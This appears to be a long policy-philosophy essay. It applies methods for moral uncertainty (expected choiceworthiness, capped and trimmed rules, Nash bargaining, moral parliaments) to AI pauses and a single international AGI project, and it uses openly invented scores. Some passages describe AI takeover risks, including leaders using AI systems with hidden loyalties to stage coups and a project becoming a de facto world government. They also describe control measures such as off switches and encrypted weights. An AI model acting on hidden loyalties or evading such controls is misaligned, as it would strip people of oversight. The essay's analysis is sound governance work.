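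The cap also hides differences that ought to matter. Baker imagines an agent with a credence of 0.49 in a theory with 100,000 points at stake and 0.51 in a theory with 10,000. The function brings both figures so close to the cap that they count as equal, so the agent follows the second theory. The worked example has the same problem, if we take 0 as each column's neutral point. At the original credences, the pause wins when k is 1, but the staged regime overtakes it at a k of about 3 and stays ahead. When k is 10, the single project scores 1,000 on survival, the pause 850 and the staged regime 500. The function turns all three into roughly 100, so making survival more important has left it with almost no effect on the choice among them.

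Baker's other objection is that the decision-maker should also be unsure whether this much caution is right. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.99 to the capped rule and 0.01 to plain MEC, and weighs the two methods as MEC weighs standards. Under MEC, the single project's lead over the pause grows without limit as k rises, while under the capped rule it trails by at most about 28 points. The single project therefore wins again once k exceeds about 467. This calculation assumes that the two methods' totals share a scale, and Baker says there is no accepted theory for choosing under uncertainty about methods. One reply is that people should follow the true decision theory whatever they believe about it, but a defender of MEC who says this would have to explain why people shouldn't also follow the true moral theory whatever they believe about it.

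Knowledge-first decision theory allows an agent to ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if she gives it some credence. She can know that the mugger is lying and keep her wallet. This would help MEC only if she knew that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Baker argues that we don't know that there are no absolute prohibitions, or that longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should often govern what we do now, is false. We also don't know that a familiar theory is correct rather than a version of it with stakes a thousand times higher. Both versions give the same verdicts and explanations, so the usual ways of testing a moral theory can't tell them apart.

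He adds an argument about borderline cases. A decision-maker who dismisses a survival standard as fanatical when its multiplier is just above the threshold could easily have mistakenly dismissed one just below it, so her belief is too unreliable to be knowledge. This argument protects only theories near the threshold, which barely take over the decision. Theories with stakes billions of times higher need the argument from identical verdicts.

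Normalization rescales the standards to give each equal influence, which cancels k. The pause then scores 73 at the original credences, whether extinction would mean losing 8 billion lives or 8 trillion. Baker objects that this makes MEC insensitive to real differences in stakes. He imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and to Dudeism, a joke religion that teaches people to take it easy and was inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*. She should surely put far more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

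Makins favours an approach that uses the strength of the desires the decision-maker would have if a theory were true, which offers another way to avoid swamping. Instrumental rationality doesn't require her to want something a billion times more because a theory assigns it a billion times more value. Swamping would then affect only people whose desires are that extreme. Makins acknowledges that this solution fails if judging an act to be right necessarily produces an overriding desire to do it. It also creates a problem for public decisions, because an official who would be unmoved by the loss of all future generations, even if she became convinced that it mattered, could ignore it without being irrational.

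Defenders of MEC could accept fanaticism. Baker says they would then have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, which would lead them into comparative religion and mysticism. He concludes that fanaticism makes MEC much less plausible than rivals without the problem, including My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament. But those methods have other faults, such as giving results that depend on how one counts theories or orders the votes.

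### Trimmed means and medians for artificial agents

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats fanaticism as a problem in designing machines that can win public trust. In the paper, credence in a theory reflects how much a society supports it, so a fanatical theory resembles a tiny minority dictating to everyone else.

In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning building has time to enter only one room. A person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are behind a closed door on the left. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left room, where it can expect to save two people. Its deontological theory favours the person it can see. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and scores the left room −1 and the right −2, while deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. MEC gives −100.99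 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, against the theory that nearly everyone supports.

Szabo and colleagues call a method fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add theories with no more than that much combined credence that then dictate the ranking. The definition excludes harmless tie-breaking, as when two theories with equal credence disagree symmetrically and a third with a credence of 0.01 settles the matter. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however low. Choosing the option whose worst score is best is also fanatical at every level, because that rule ignores credence.

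The trimmed mean and the highest median are two proposed replacements for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The trimmed mean works like MEC but first drops an option's most extreme scores at both ends, up to a set share of credence. This keeps any theory whose credence is no greater than that share from taking over the decision through extreme scores. The highest median ranks each option by its middle score, with the scores weighted by credence, and is never fanatical.

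In the worked example, the pause scores 85 under the highest-median rule, the staged regime 50, competition 30 and the single project 20. As k rises, the pause and the staged regime both reach 100 and tie, but the single project stays at 20. Trimming 10% changes nothing at the original credences because every standard has more than 10% credence, so the single project still takes over when k passes 6. Trimming 15% has an odd effect because the definition does not redistribute the credence it removes. The staged regime loses the 15 points contributed by its best score, on process, while the pause loses nothing when its 0 on fairness is removed.

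These methods also become insensitive to stakes. A standard with a credence above 0.5 always supplies the median, so the other standards have no influence, however much is at stake under them. If survival's credence is 0.49 and the other standards keep their proportions, the pause beats the single project by 85 to 20 on the median. At 0.51, the single project beats the pause by 100 to 85. An official could hardly defend a difference of 0.02 in credence, so she would be unwise to let the decision depend on it. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise, but leave that for later work.

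### Bargaining with a standard that has little to lose

The Nash bargaining solution is not immune to fanaticism, although the size of a standard's scale makes no difference to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt analyse a choice between two options, A and B, in which lotteries are also allowed. Standard 1 has high credence and favours A, while standard 2 has low credence and favours B. The solution is B, with no chance of A, when

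p₂ ÷ p₁ > [(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) ÷ (CW₁(B) − d₁)] × [(CW₂(B) − d₂) ÷ (CW₂(B) − CW₂(A))]

The first bracket is the loss on standard 1 from conceding, divided by the loss on standard 1 if talks then broke down. The second bracket equals 1 if breakdown and conceding are equally bad on standard 2.

Suppose the credences are 0.99 and 0.01, and the second bracket is 1. The left side is then 1/99, so B wins if, on standard 1, the further loss from breakdown is more than 99 times the loss from conceding. Measured from A, this means breakdown must be more than 100 times as bad as conceding. If it is only 10 times as bad, the solution is a lottery with a 10% chance of B. The threshold rises if breakdown is also worse than conceding on standard 2. If it is twice as bad on standard 2, the threshold on standard 1 is 199 times.

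In the worked example, let survival have a credence of 0.99 and process 0.01, and let the options be the pause and the staged regime. Choosing the staged regime over the pause lowers the survival score by 35 points. If breakdown is no worse than the pause on the process standard, the staged regime wins outright only if breakdown scores below −3,415 on survival. That condition is very demanding, because the best and worst of the four strategies are only 100 points apart. With continued competition as the disagreement point, the solution is the pause. But if the disagreement point were a war between AI powers, its survival score might well be low enough, and a standard on which war was no great loss could then determine the choice with almost no credence.

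Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, because the answer depends on which disagreement point the theorist chooses. They consider bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC. But if the disagreement point is continued competition, fairness has a veto even without extreme scores.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

It isn't obvious that a good method should avoid fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even a very small credence that they can suffer gives them enormous weight in her decision. She devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. Anyone who finds this unreasonable has to say at what point the number of insects should stop affecting her decision.

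*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard that is with a chain of gambles. The first gamble exchanges a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as large. Each later gamble multiplies the prize by ten again and reduces the chance of winning by a thousandth of its value. Every exchange seems worth making, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about one in 22,000.

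A theory that approves the whole sequence is reckless, because it gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. A theory that refuses some step is timid, because it rejects an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very small extra risk. The remaining option is to approve every step but reject the whole sequence, which gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

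When a standard's stakes rise as its credence falls, a method for moral uncertainty must be reckless, be timid, or give up transitivity. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is reckless, because a standard with very low credence can decide the choice if its stakes are high enough. Baker's capped utility function is timid, because beyond some point higher stakes no longer make up for lower credence. The trimmed mean and the highest median are also timid, and they can't produce cycles because they give each option a single number. Pairwise voting in the moral parliament can produce cycles, so it gives up transitivity.

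Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that recklessness is the least bad of these. His subject is uncertainty about outcomes, but his arguments carry over to moral uncertainty if MEC's analogy between the two holds. He argues that people who reject every fanatical gamble must either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their verdicts. Their choices can also depend on things they can't affect. If the value of the world as a whole has a cap, an extra life is worth less the more value the world already contains. An official who held such a view might need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt before choosing between the pause and the staged regime. Capping only the difference that humanity makes would avoid this. But Forethought points out that such a view can rank one option above another even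 when the lower-ranked option is at least as likely to reach every level of total value.

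## How the methods set the length of a pause

The worked example treats the verified pause as a single option, but governments that agreed to pause would have to decide for how long. That depends on how much each extra year would improve safety, and on whether people who die waiting count for more or less than people who might live later.

### Waiting on behalf of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out the best launch date for people who already exist. He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When x is the probability of failure,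 launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold is as high as 97% almost entirely because life expectancy after launch is 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and if life also became twice as good, it would be 67%.

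Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction g every year that researchers keep working on safety. The best delay is then

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r = −ln(1 − g). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a risk today of 50%, the formula gives these results.

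| Yearly cut in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to stop waiting. In the 10% row, the wait ends when another year would improve the odds of success by only about 2.4%, because by then roughly that share of people would die during the year.

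Changing the assumptions moves the 9.4 years in the 10% row, though not very far. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future, the distant centuries matter less and the best delay rises to 11.3 years. But if life after launch would be twice as good as life now, the same discounting shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7, because people also dislike waiting for the better life. Risk aversion lengthens the delay. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying today, so Bostrom also considers a version in which each additional year is worth less than the one before. His middle setting for this raises the 6.7 years to about 8.4.

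### A short pause at the end

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Until the most capable systems exist, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which techniques will carry over. Once they have such a system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes weeks or months of very fast progress after the capability arrives, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years and a long period with little improvement.

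In this model the best pause usually starts once the capability exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up the work before that point can even help, because the period of fast safety progress then comes sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. She starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Her best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is closer to the conditional pauses of the staged regime than to a pause with a fixed end date.

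The best delay also depends on how many years a person has left. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic formula gives a delay of 12.7 years for someone with a remaining life expectancy of 60 years, and about four months for someone with 10. Giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the pause, if the old and the sick count as worse off. Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries are younger on average and so might have reason to prefer waiting. He answers that they also die younger, and on average still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

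The pause would be longer under a view of fairness that treats dying before about 70 as a misfortune but holds that living much longer adds little. The young then have the strongest claim, and a risky launch threatens the years they could otherwise expect. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age only because old people today are often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

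### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom had reached a very different result in 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*, by counting everyone who might ever live. On his cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could delay settlement by decades at most. He concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

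This reasoning gives a pause of about 170 years for a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, assuming that each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value and that nothing else threatens civilisation. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe every year, the best pause would fall to about 38 years. So the estimate of background risk matters a great deal even to someone who cares only about the long-term future.

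The 2003 paper already acknowledged that a person who counted only existing people would have to balance speed against safety. When critics objected to the 2026 paper online, Bostrom replied that he would not defend its standpoint as the correct one, but that it might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'".

The worked example has no delegates for this view. Fairness comes closest, but it gives extra weight to the worst off, while most of Bostrom's calculations count everyone alive equally. Suppose one group of delegates represented existing people, another represented all future people, and both accepted a 50% risk falling by 10% a year. The first group would want a pause of 9.4 years and the second a pause of 38 years. Both would prefer 9.4 years to anything shorter, so they would disagree morally only about the years after that. If the risk today were 5%, the first group would want to launch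 immediately and the second would still want to wait about 16 years. Whether the two groups disagree about the next decade therefore depends on how high they estimate the risk to be.

### Objections to the existing-people view

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences, such as the wish many have for humanity to continue after they die. He thinks most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but nothing in Bostrom's model rules it out.

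Häggström also objects that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, but not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. In a moral parliament, the process delegates would raise this objection, and could do so without disputing any of the calculations. Bostrom made a similar point when he replied to another critic that a patient decides whether to have an operation but may still want someone to work out the odds.

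Häggström isn't satisfied by the disclaimer that the paper covers only one moral perspective. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom accepts that people may well quote the paper this way. The abstract increases this risk because it mentions the person-affecting stance only briefly before the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

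Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The formula then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop. This explains why someone might treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't answer the point about future generations.

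Even a modest concern for future generations can make the pause much longer. One reader reworked Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those who come later. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice would extend the pause from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

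Some people in the effective altruism community argue that the usual longtermist case for delay depends on an assumption that utilitarians shouldn't make, which is that nothing of comparable value would replace humanity. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* applies most clearly to an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation at all. AI systems that replaced humanity might settle the galaxies themselves, and their lives might be as valuable as ours, in which case an impartial utilitarian would have lost much less. On this argument, people who still want to wait are mostly expressing a preference for the human species, and if only people alive today are left to consider, the case for speed looks strong unless the risk is high.

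A defender of delay can reply that AI systems may not be conscious, or may not pursue anything worthwhile. Critics answer that the evidence for these claims is thin and that AI values could just as well turn out better than ours. But the argument for delay fails only if the expected value of a civilisation of AI successors is about equal to that of a human one, or higher. If it were 99% as high, each percentage point of risk removed would justify 100,000 years of delay instead of 10 million, which is still far longer than any pause under discussion.

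Other standards support delay without this assumption. Under the survival standard, a permanent loss of human control counts as failure whatever the successors are like. Under the process standard, one can object that nobody agreed to be replaced. A decision-maker who is unsure about utilitarianism can give these non-utilitarian reasons some credence.

### Choosing a length between 0 and 20 years

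Suppose governments can choose any pause from 0 to 20 years. A decision-maker has a credence of 0.30 in a standard on which delay helps and 0.70 in one on which it hurts. As before, these numbers are invented. Each standard scores its worst length 0 and its best 1. On the second standard, the score falls steadily as the pause gets longer, so a pause of t years scores 1 − t/20.

If the other standard rises equally steadily, a pause of t years scores t/20 on it. Each added year then changes expected choiceworthiness by (0.30 − 0.70)/20, or −0.02, so MEC selects no pause at all. It would select the full 20 years if the credence in delay were even slightly above 0.50. With each standard's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the length that maximizes

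(t/20)^0.30 × (1 − t/20)^0.70

The answer is 6 years, which is 30% of the range.

Now suppose that the benefits of delay come early, so that a pause of t years scores √(t/20) and five years bring half the benefit of 20. MEC then selects a pause of about 11 months, and Nash bargaining selects one of about 3.5 years. The table shows how these results change with the credence in the standard that favors delay.

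| Credence in delay | Steady benefit: MEC | Steady benefit: Nash | Early benefit: MEC | Early benefit: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 years | 6 years | 0.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.50 | All lengths tie | 10 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.60 | 20 years | 12 years | 11.3 years | 8.6 years |

At a credence of 0.30, early benefits lengthen the pause under MEC because the gains from the first months now outweigh the losses. They shorten it under bargaining because a short pause already achieves most of what matters under the standard that favors delay, which leaves less to gain from a longer one. The gap between the methods shrinks from 6 years to about 2.6 years. If the benefits come earlier still, following the fifth root of t/20, the pause is about 11 months under MEC and 19 months under bargaining.

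The moral parliament gives a similar result. Its delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with a 30% chance of a 20-year pause and a 70% chance of none. When the benefits are steady, no length is better for both sides than this lottery, so the 70 delegates who want no pause get their way. When the benefits grow with the square root of the pause's length, every pause between 1.8 and 6 years is better for both sides than the lottery, so the 30 delegates who want delay can bargain for one. The model doesn't determine which length in that range they would get.

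If Bostrom is right that safety progress is fastest just after the capability arrives, the choice of method matters least for a pause that begins then. It matters more for an earlier pause, when safety gains are probably steadier. A decision-maker with a credence of 0.30 in delay might then choose no pause today under MEC but a pause of several years under bargaining.

These results also depend on the scales and the disagreement point. If the standard that favors delay has more than 4.7 times as much at stake as the other, MEC selects the full 20 years even with the square root, and the ratio in *Astronomical Waste* is far higher. Nash bargaining is unaffected by this ratio. But if the disagreement point is no pause, the standard that loses from delay can veto any pause, just as fairness could veto every alternative to continued competition.

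### Enforcement and rivals who catch up

All these calculations assume that someone can set the length of a pause and enforce it. Bostrom calls the real situation a problem of second best, because the ideal length may be unattainable and trying to reach it may do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If a government exempts its military, work may move to places with less oversight. Signatories may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterward is sudden and more dangerous.

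A pause might also never end. In the basic model, a decision-maker who repeats the calculation a year later finds that the best remaining delay is a year shorter, because the risk has fallen. But Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single dominant project or an international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

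The form of the pause affects which of these dangers is greatest. A leading developer could spend its lead on extra precautions, and the pause would end when a rival caught up. Bostrom finds this version relatively attractive but says that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and might become permanent for political reasons. An international ban with inspections would be the hardest to evade, but it would need the strongest enforcement, and the machinery for this could lead towards global tyranny. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle.

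*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same trade-off for a single laboratory. It separates the danger of the next step in capability from the danger of the systems that already exist. A pause removes only the first danger. Another month of research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk that existing systems add during that month. The calculation is harder if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the laboratory will have more of it when work resumes.

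*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a monitored pause between a leader and a follower. If both sides comply, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years. In the baseline, the chance of global catastrophe is 80% if the two race, 6.7% after a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3% after one of 36 months. If capabilities would take off over 36 months instead of 18, these chances are 87%, 26.1% and 10.3%. The figures come from assumptions about the hazards, so they don't measure how dangerous a race would actually be.

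If we accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, the moral disagreement nearly disappears. The third year of the pause would reduce existing people's life expectancy by about 2.5% because some would die waiting, but the lower risk would more than offset this, for a net gain of about 2%. A standard that counts future generations would favour the third year even more strongly. But in the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a proposed 36-month agreement can support no review date later than month 19, or month 26 if the parties' safety research is matched, so both standards would favour a longer pause than the agreement could sustain.

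## How the methods judge a single AI project

Rivals keep to a pause only while each believes the others are complying. A single project avoids this problem because it leaves no rivals. Most proposals for a single project concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

### The proposals and the steps of 2026

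The proposals differ mainly over who would be in charge. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one way the race could end, according to 新智元's article *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026).

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It models the project on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project and pay for it. The project would hire one or more companies to build the systems, and its members would ban very large training runs elsewhere unless the project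 approved them.

No government has adopted anything like this. In October 2026 Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. The announcement, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) quotes in full, says the force will coordinate federal efforts and does not mention merging companies. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Canada and Germany are jointly paying for a safety-focused model from LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's startup, as TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The project is international, but it adds a developer to the field.

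The companies themselves have asked for something closer to the staged regime. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, adds that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal. Opponents of state control think Congress was right not to act. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says every major technological revolution brings calls for central management.

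### The case on each standard

The survival argument for a single AI project is that developers who fear losing a race neglect safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined how much of the race a merger would remove. Racing between Western companies would mostly stop, but regulation might also reduce it, and competition gives companies reasons to expose one another's mistakes. The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling all Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down later. But China might respond by centralizing as well, or by trying harder to steal the finished model. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

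This matters a great deal to the worked example, whose scores are invented. The single project overtakes the pause under MEC only because it scores 100 on survival and the pause scores 85. If China's reaction lowered the project's score to 85, no increase in the stakes of survival would put it ahead. A Western project also differs slightly from the option in the table, which puts all frontier work in one place.

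For flourishing, the main worry is concentrated power. A merger removes the other organisations skilled enough to spot wrongdoing and ties the remaining one closely to a single government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could be worse than earlier concentrations of power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but leaders with advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal only to the leaders, and the builders of those systems could hide such loyalties. A few people might also keep the best tools for strategy, persuasion and cyberattack to themselves. Among other safeguards, the paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single project makes that impossible unless it lets outside companies adapt and sell its models.

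The danger grows if the project succeeds. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could use it to reach superintelligence quickly, gain an overwhelming advantage, and become the world's government in practice. Forethought says this depends on how fast progress is, how long it continues, and how few actors control it. Nobody has observed such a transition, so the evidence is an argument about how it could happen. This possibility is still a reason to prefer having several governments in charge, because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

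There are fairness arguments for and against a single project. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply, and a monopoly does not. But a treaty can promise benefits to countries that build no AI, which companies in a market have no duty to provide. Forethought would reserve 10% of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population.

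On process, Forethought admits that its list of nine founding countries, which have under a tenth of the world's population, is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's people. It defends the restriction partly by its results. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only tenfold or so. Forethought also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31% in the countries likeliest to join. These arguments are about moral diversity and the risk of dictatorship, so they mostly concern the flourishing standard. Someone who accepts the process standard can agree with them and still think that the people left out had a right to be asked.

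In 2024 Forethought guessed, with great uncertainty, that centralizing Western development was "probably net bad". In a 2026 note it tentatively called an international project the most desirable feasible plan. These views can be consistent because the later plan puts several governments in control, and because Forethought had already said in 2024 that the gap between good and bad designs of a project is larger than the gap between having one project and having several. A method that gives "the single project" only one score on each standard can't capture these differences in design.

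### Three ways to count process

A single AI project is hard for the methods to judge, partly because it is close to all-or-nothing and partly because the process standard gives two separate grounds for objecting to it. One is how the project is run, if few people can inspect it or dismiss its leaders. The other is how it was created. A project created by emergency order and one created by a treaty that every member's parliament ratified could have identical rules afterwards, but only the first would be open to the second objection.

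The worked example treats process as a score. When survival has ten times as much at stake as the other standards, MEC puts the single project 24 points ahead of the pause. Because process has a credence of only 0.15, the project's process score would have to fall from 0 to below −160 to reverse this, widening its gap with the pause on process from 60 points to more than 220. The threshold drops by another 40 points for each further unit of the multiplier, reaching −3,760 when survival has a hundred times as much at stake. Scoring process this way misrepresents the view that larger benefits can't simply make up for a lack of consent.

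She might prefer to treat process as an absolute constraint, such as a ban on taking control of everyone's future without their agreement. Any credence in the constraint then settles the choice, for the reason given in the discussion of infinite stakes. If the ban is worded so that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent, it also forbids continued competition, and perhaps the staged regime. Many people who believe in constraints think they give way when enough lives are at stake. Someone then has to say how many lives, and MEC treats the rule as a very large score.

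On a third view, process is a condition on who may decide. An estate agent may be right that a family should sell its house and still have no power to sell it. The head of a company or the president of one country may likewise have good reasons for a single project but lack the authority to impose it on everyone else. Process then drops out of the table, because it no longer counts for or against any of the four strategies. This helps the single project, which now overtakes the pause once the stakes for survival exceed 4.5 times those for the other standards, where before they had to exceed six times. But a decision-maker without authority may use the totals only to recommend a strategy. She could not force a pause on unwilling countries either.

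Treating process as a condition captures the objection to how the project came about, but it doesn't cover accountability afterwards. For example, a legislature could lawfully vote to hand the project to one man for life. It seems best to split the standard into a condition on who may found the project and a score for how well people can control it later. Someone who is unsure which of the three readings is right can't settle the question by putting all three into MEC, because the absolute constraint would again determine the result.

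Meeting the condition also takes time. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month, once AI crossed certain thresholds, and convene other nations to draft treaties. Intelsat's members took from February 1969 to May 1971 to settle the text of their permanent agreements. Governments might agree on an interim text in a month, but their parliaments and citizens would hardly have time to debate it.

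### From yes or no to terms

Another method, bargaining, treats the standards as parties negotiating over what kind of project to have, each of which can demand something in return for accepting it. Most of the terms below come from Forethought's notes. The separate risk team comes from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which also recommends plans for responding to power grabs inside the project.

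| Term | How it might work | Standards it compensates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A team separate from the project's managers estimates the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint | Survival, process | Slower work |
| Shared control | Leaders of all founding countries have access to off switches; model weights stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agree | Flourishing, process | Members may disagree in an emergency |
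| Benefit sharing | Outside countries get equity, cheap access and promises to respect their sovereignty | Fairness | Lower returns for investors |
| Limited scope | The project trains and tests the models; private companies adapt and sell them | Fairness, flourishing | More people handle powerful systems |
| Expiry date | Members must renegotiate the arrangement after some years | Flourishing, process | Rivalry may return |

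Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project with all these terms scores 90 on survival, 50 on flourishing, 60 on fairness and 60 on process. With each standard's worst outcome as the disagreement point, its Nash product is about 67, compared with 58 for the staged regime, the previous best single option. It also does better on all four standards than choosing by a single standard drawn at random in proportion to credence, which none of the original four strategies did. In a moral parliament, every group of delegates could therefore gain by agreeing to it. If the disagreement point is continued competition, the project can still be vetoed on fairness grounds, because it scores 60 on fairness and competition scores 100.

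Under MEC, by contrast, the pause remains best while survival's stakes are less than three times the others'. The project with terms is best between three and 7.5 times, and the project without terms is best above that. The terms lower the project's survival score by 10 points, and once survival counts for enough, recovering those points outweighs everything the other standards gain from the terms. Whether the terms lower the survival score at all is partly a factual question. If outside auditors catch dangerous mistakes that insiders would miss, the project with terms could score 100 on survival, and MEC would never favor dropping the terms.

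The deal is worth less if the project can break its terms later. Forethought said in 2024 that it had seen no design for checks and balances that looked nearly robust enough, and asked what would make a project respect them once it held enormous power. Suppose that if the terms are broken, the outcome scores the same on every standard as the original project. If the terms have less than an 87% chance of holding, the random draw scores higher than the deal on flourishing, so the deal is no longer acceptable by that standard. Below about 77%, the staged regime also regains its lead when worst outcomes are used as the disagreement point. Reaching 87% would take more than a signed agreement, which is why the plan gives the founders off switches and pieces of the encrypted weights.

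Voting rules need the same scrutiny. In Forethought's plan, the United States gets 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% and countries in good standing 10%. Other members can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that do so get no votes. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left out their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the threshold alone. Only a second requirement, that two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) agree, would then stop the United States from making these decisions by itself. The plan's summary includes that requirement, but the draft treaty text omits it.

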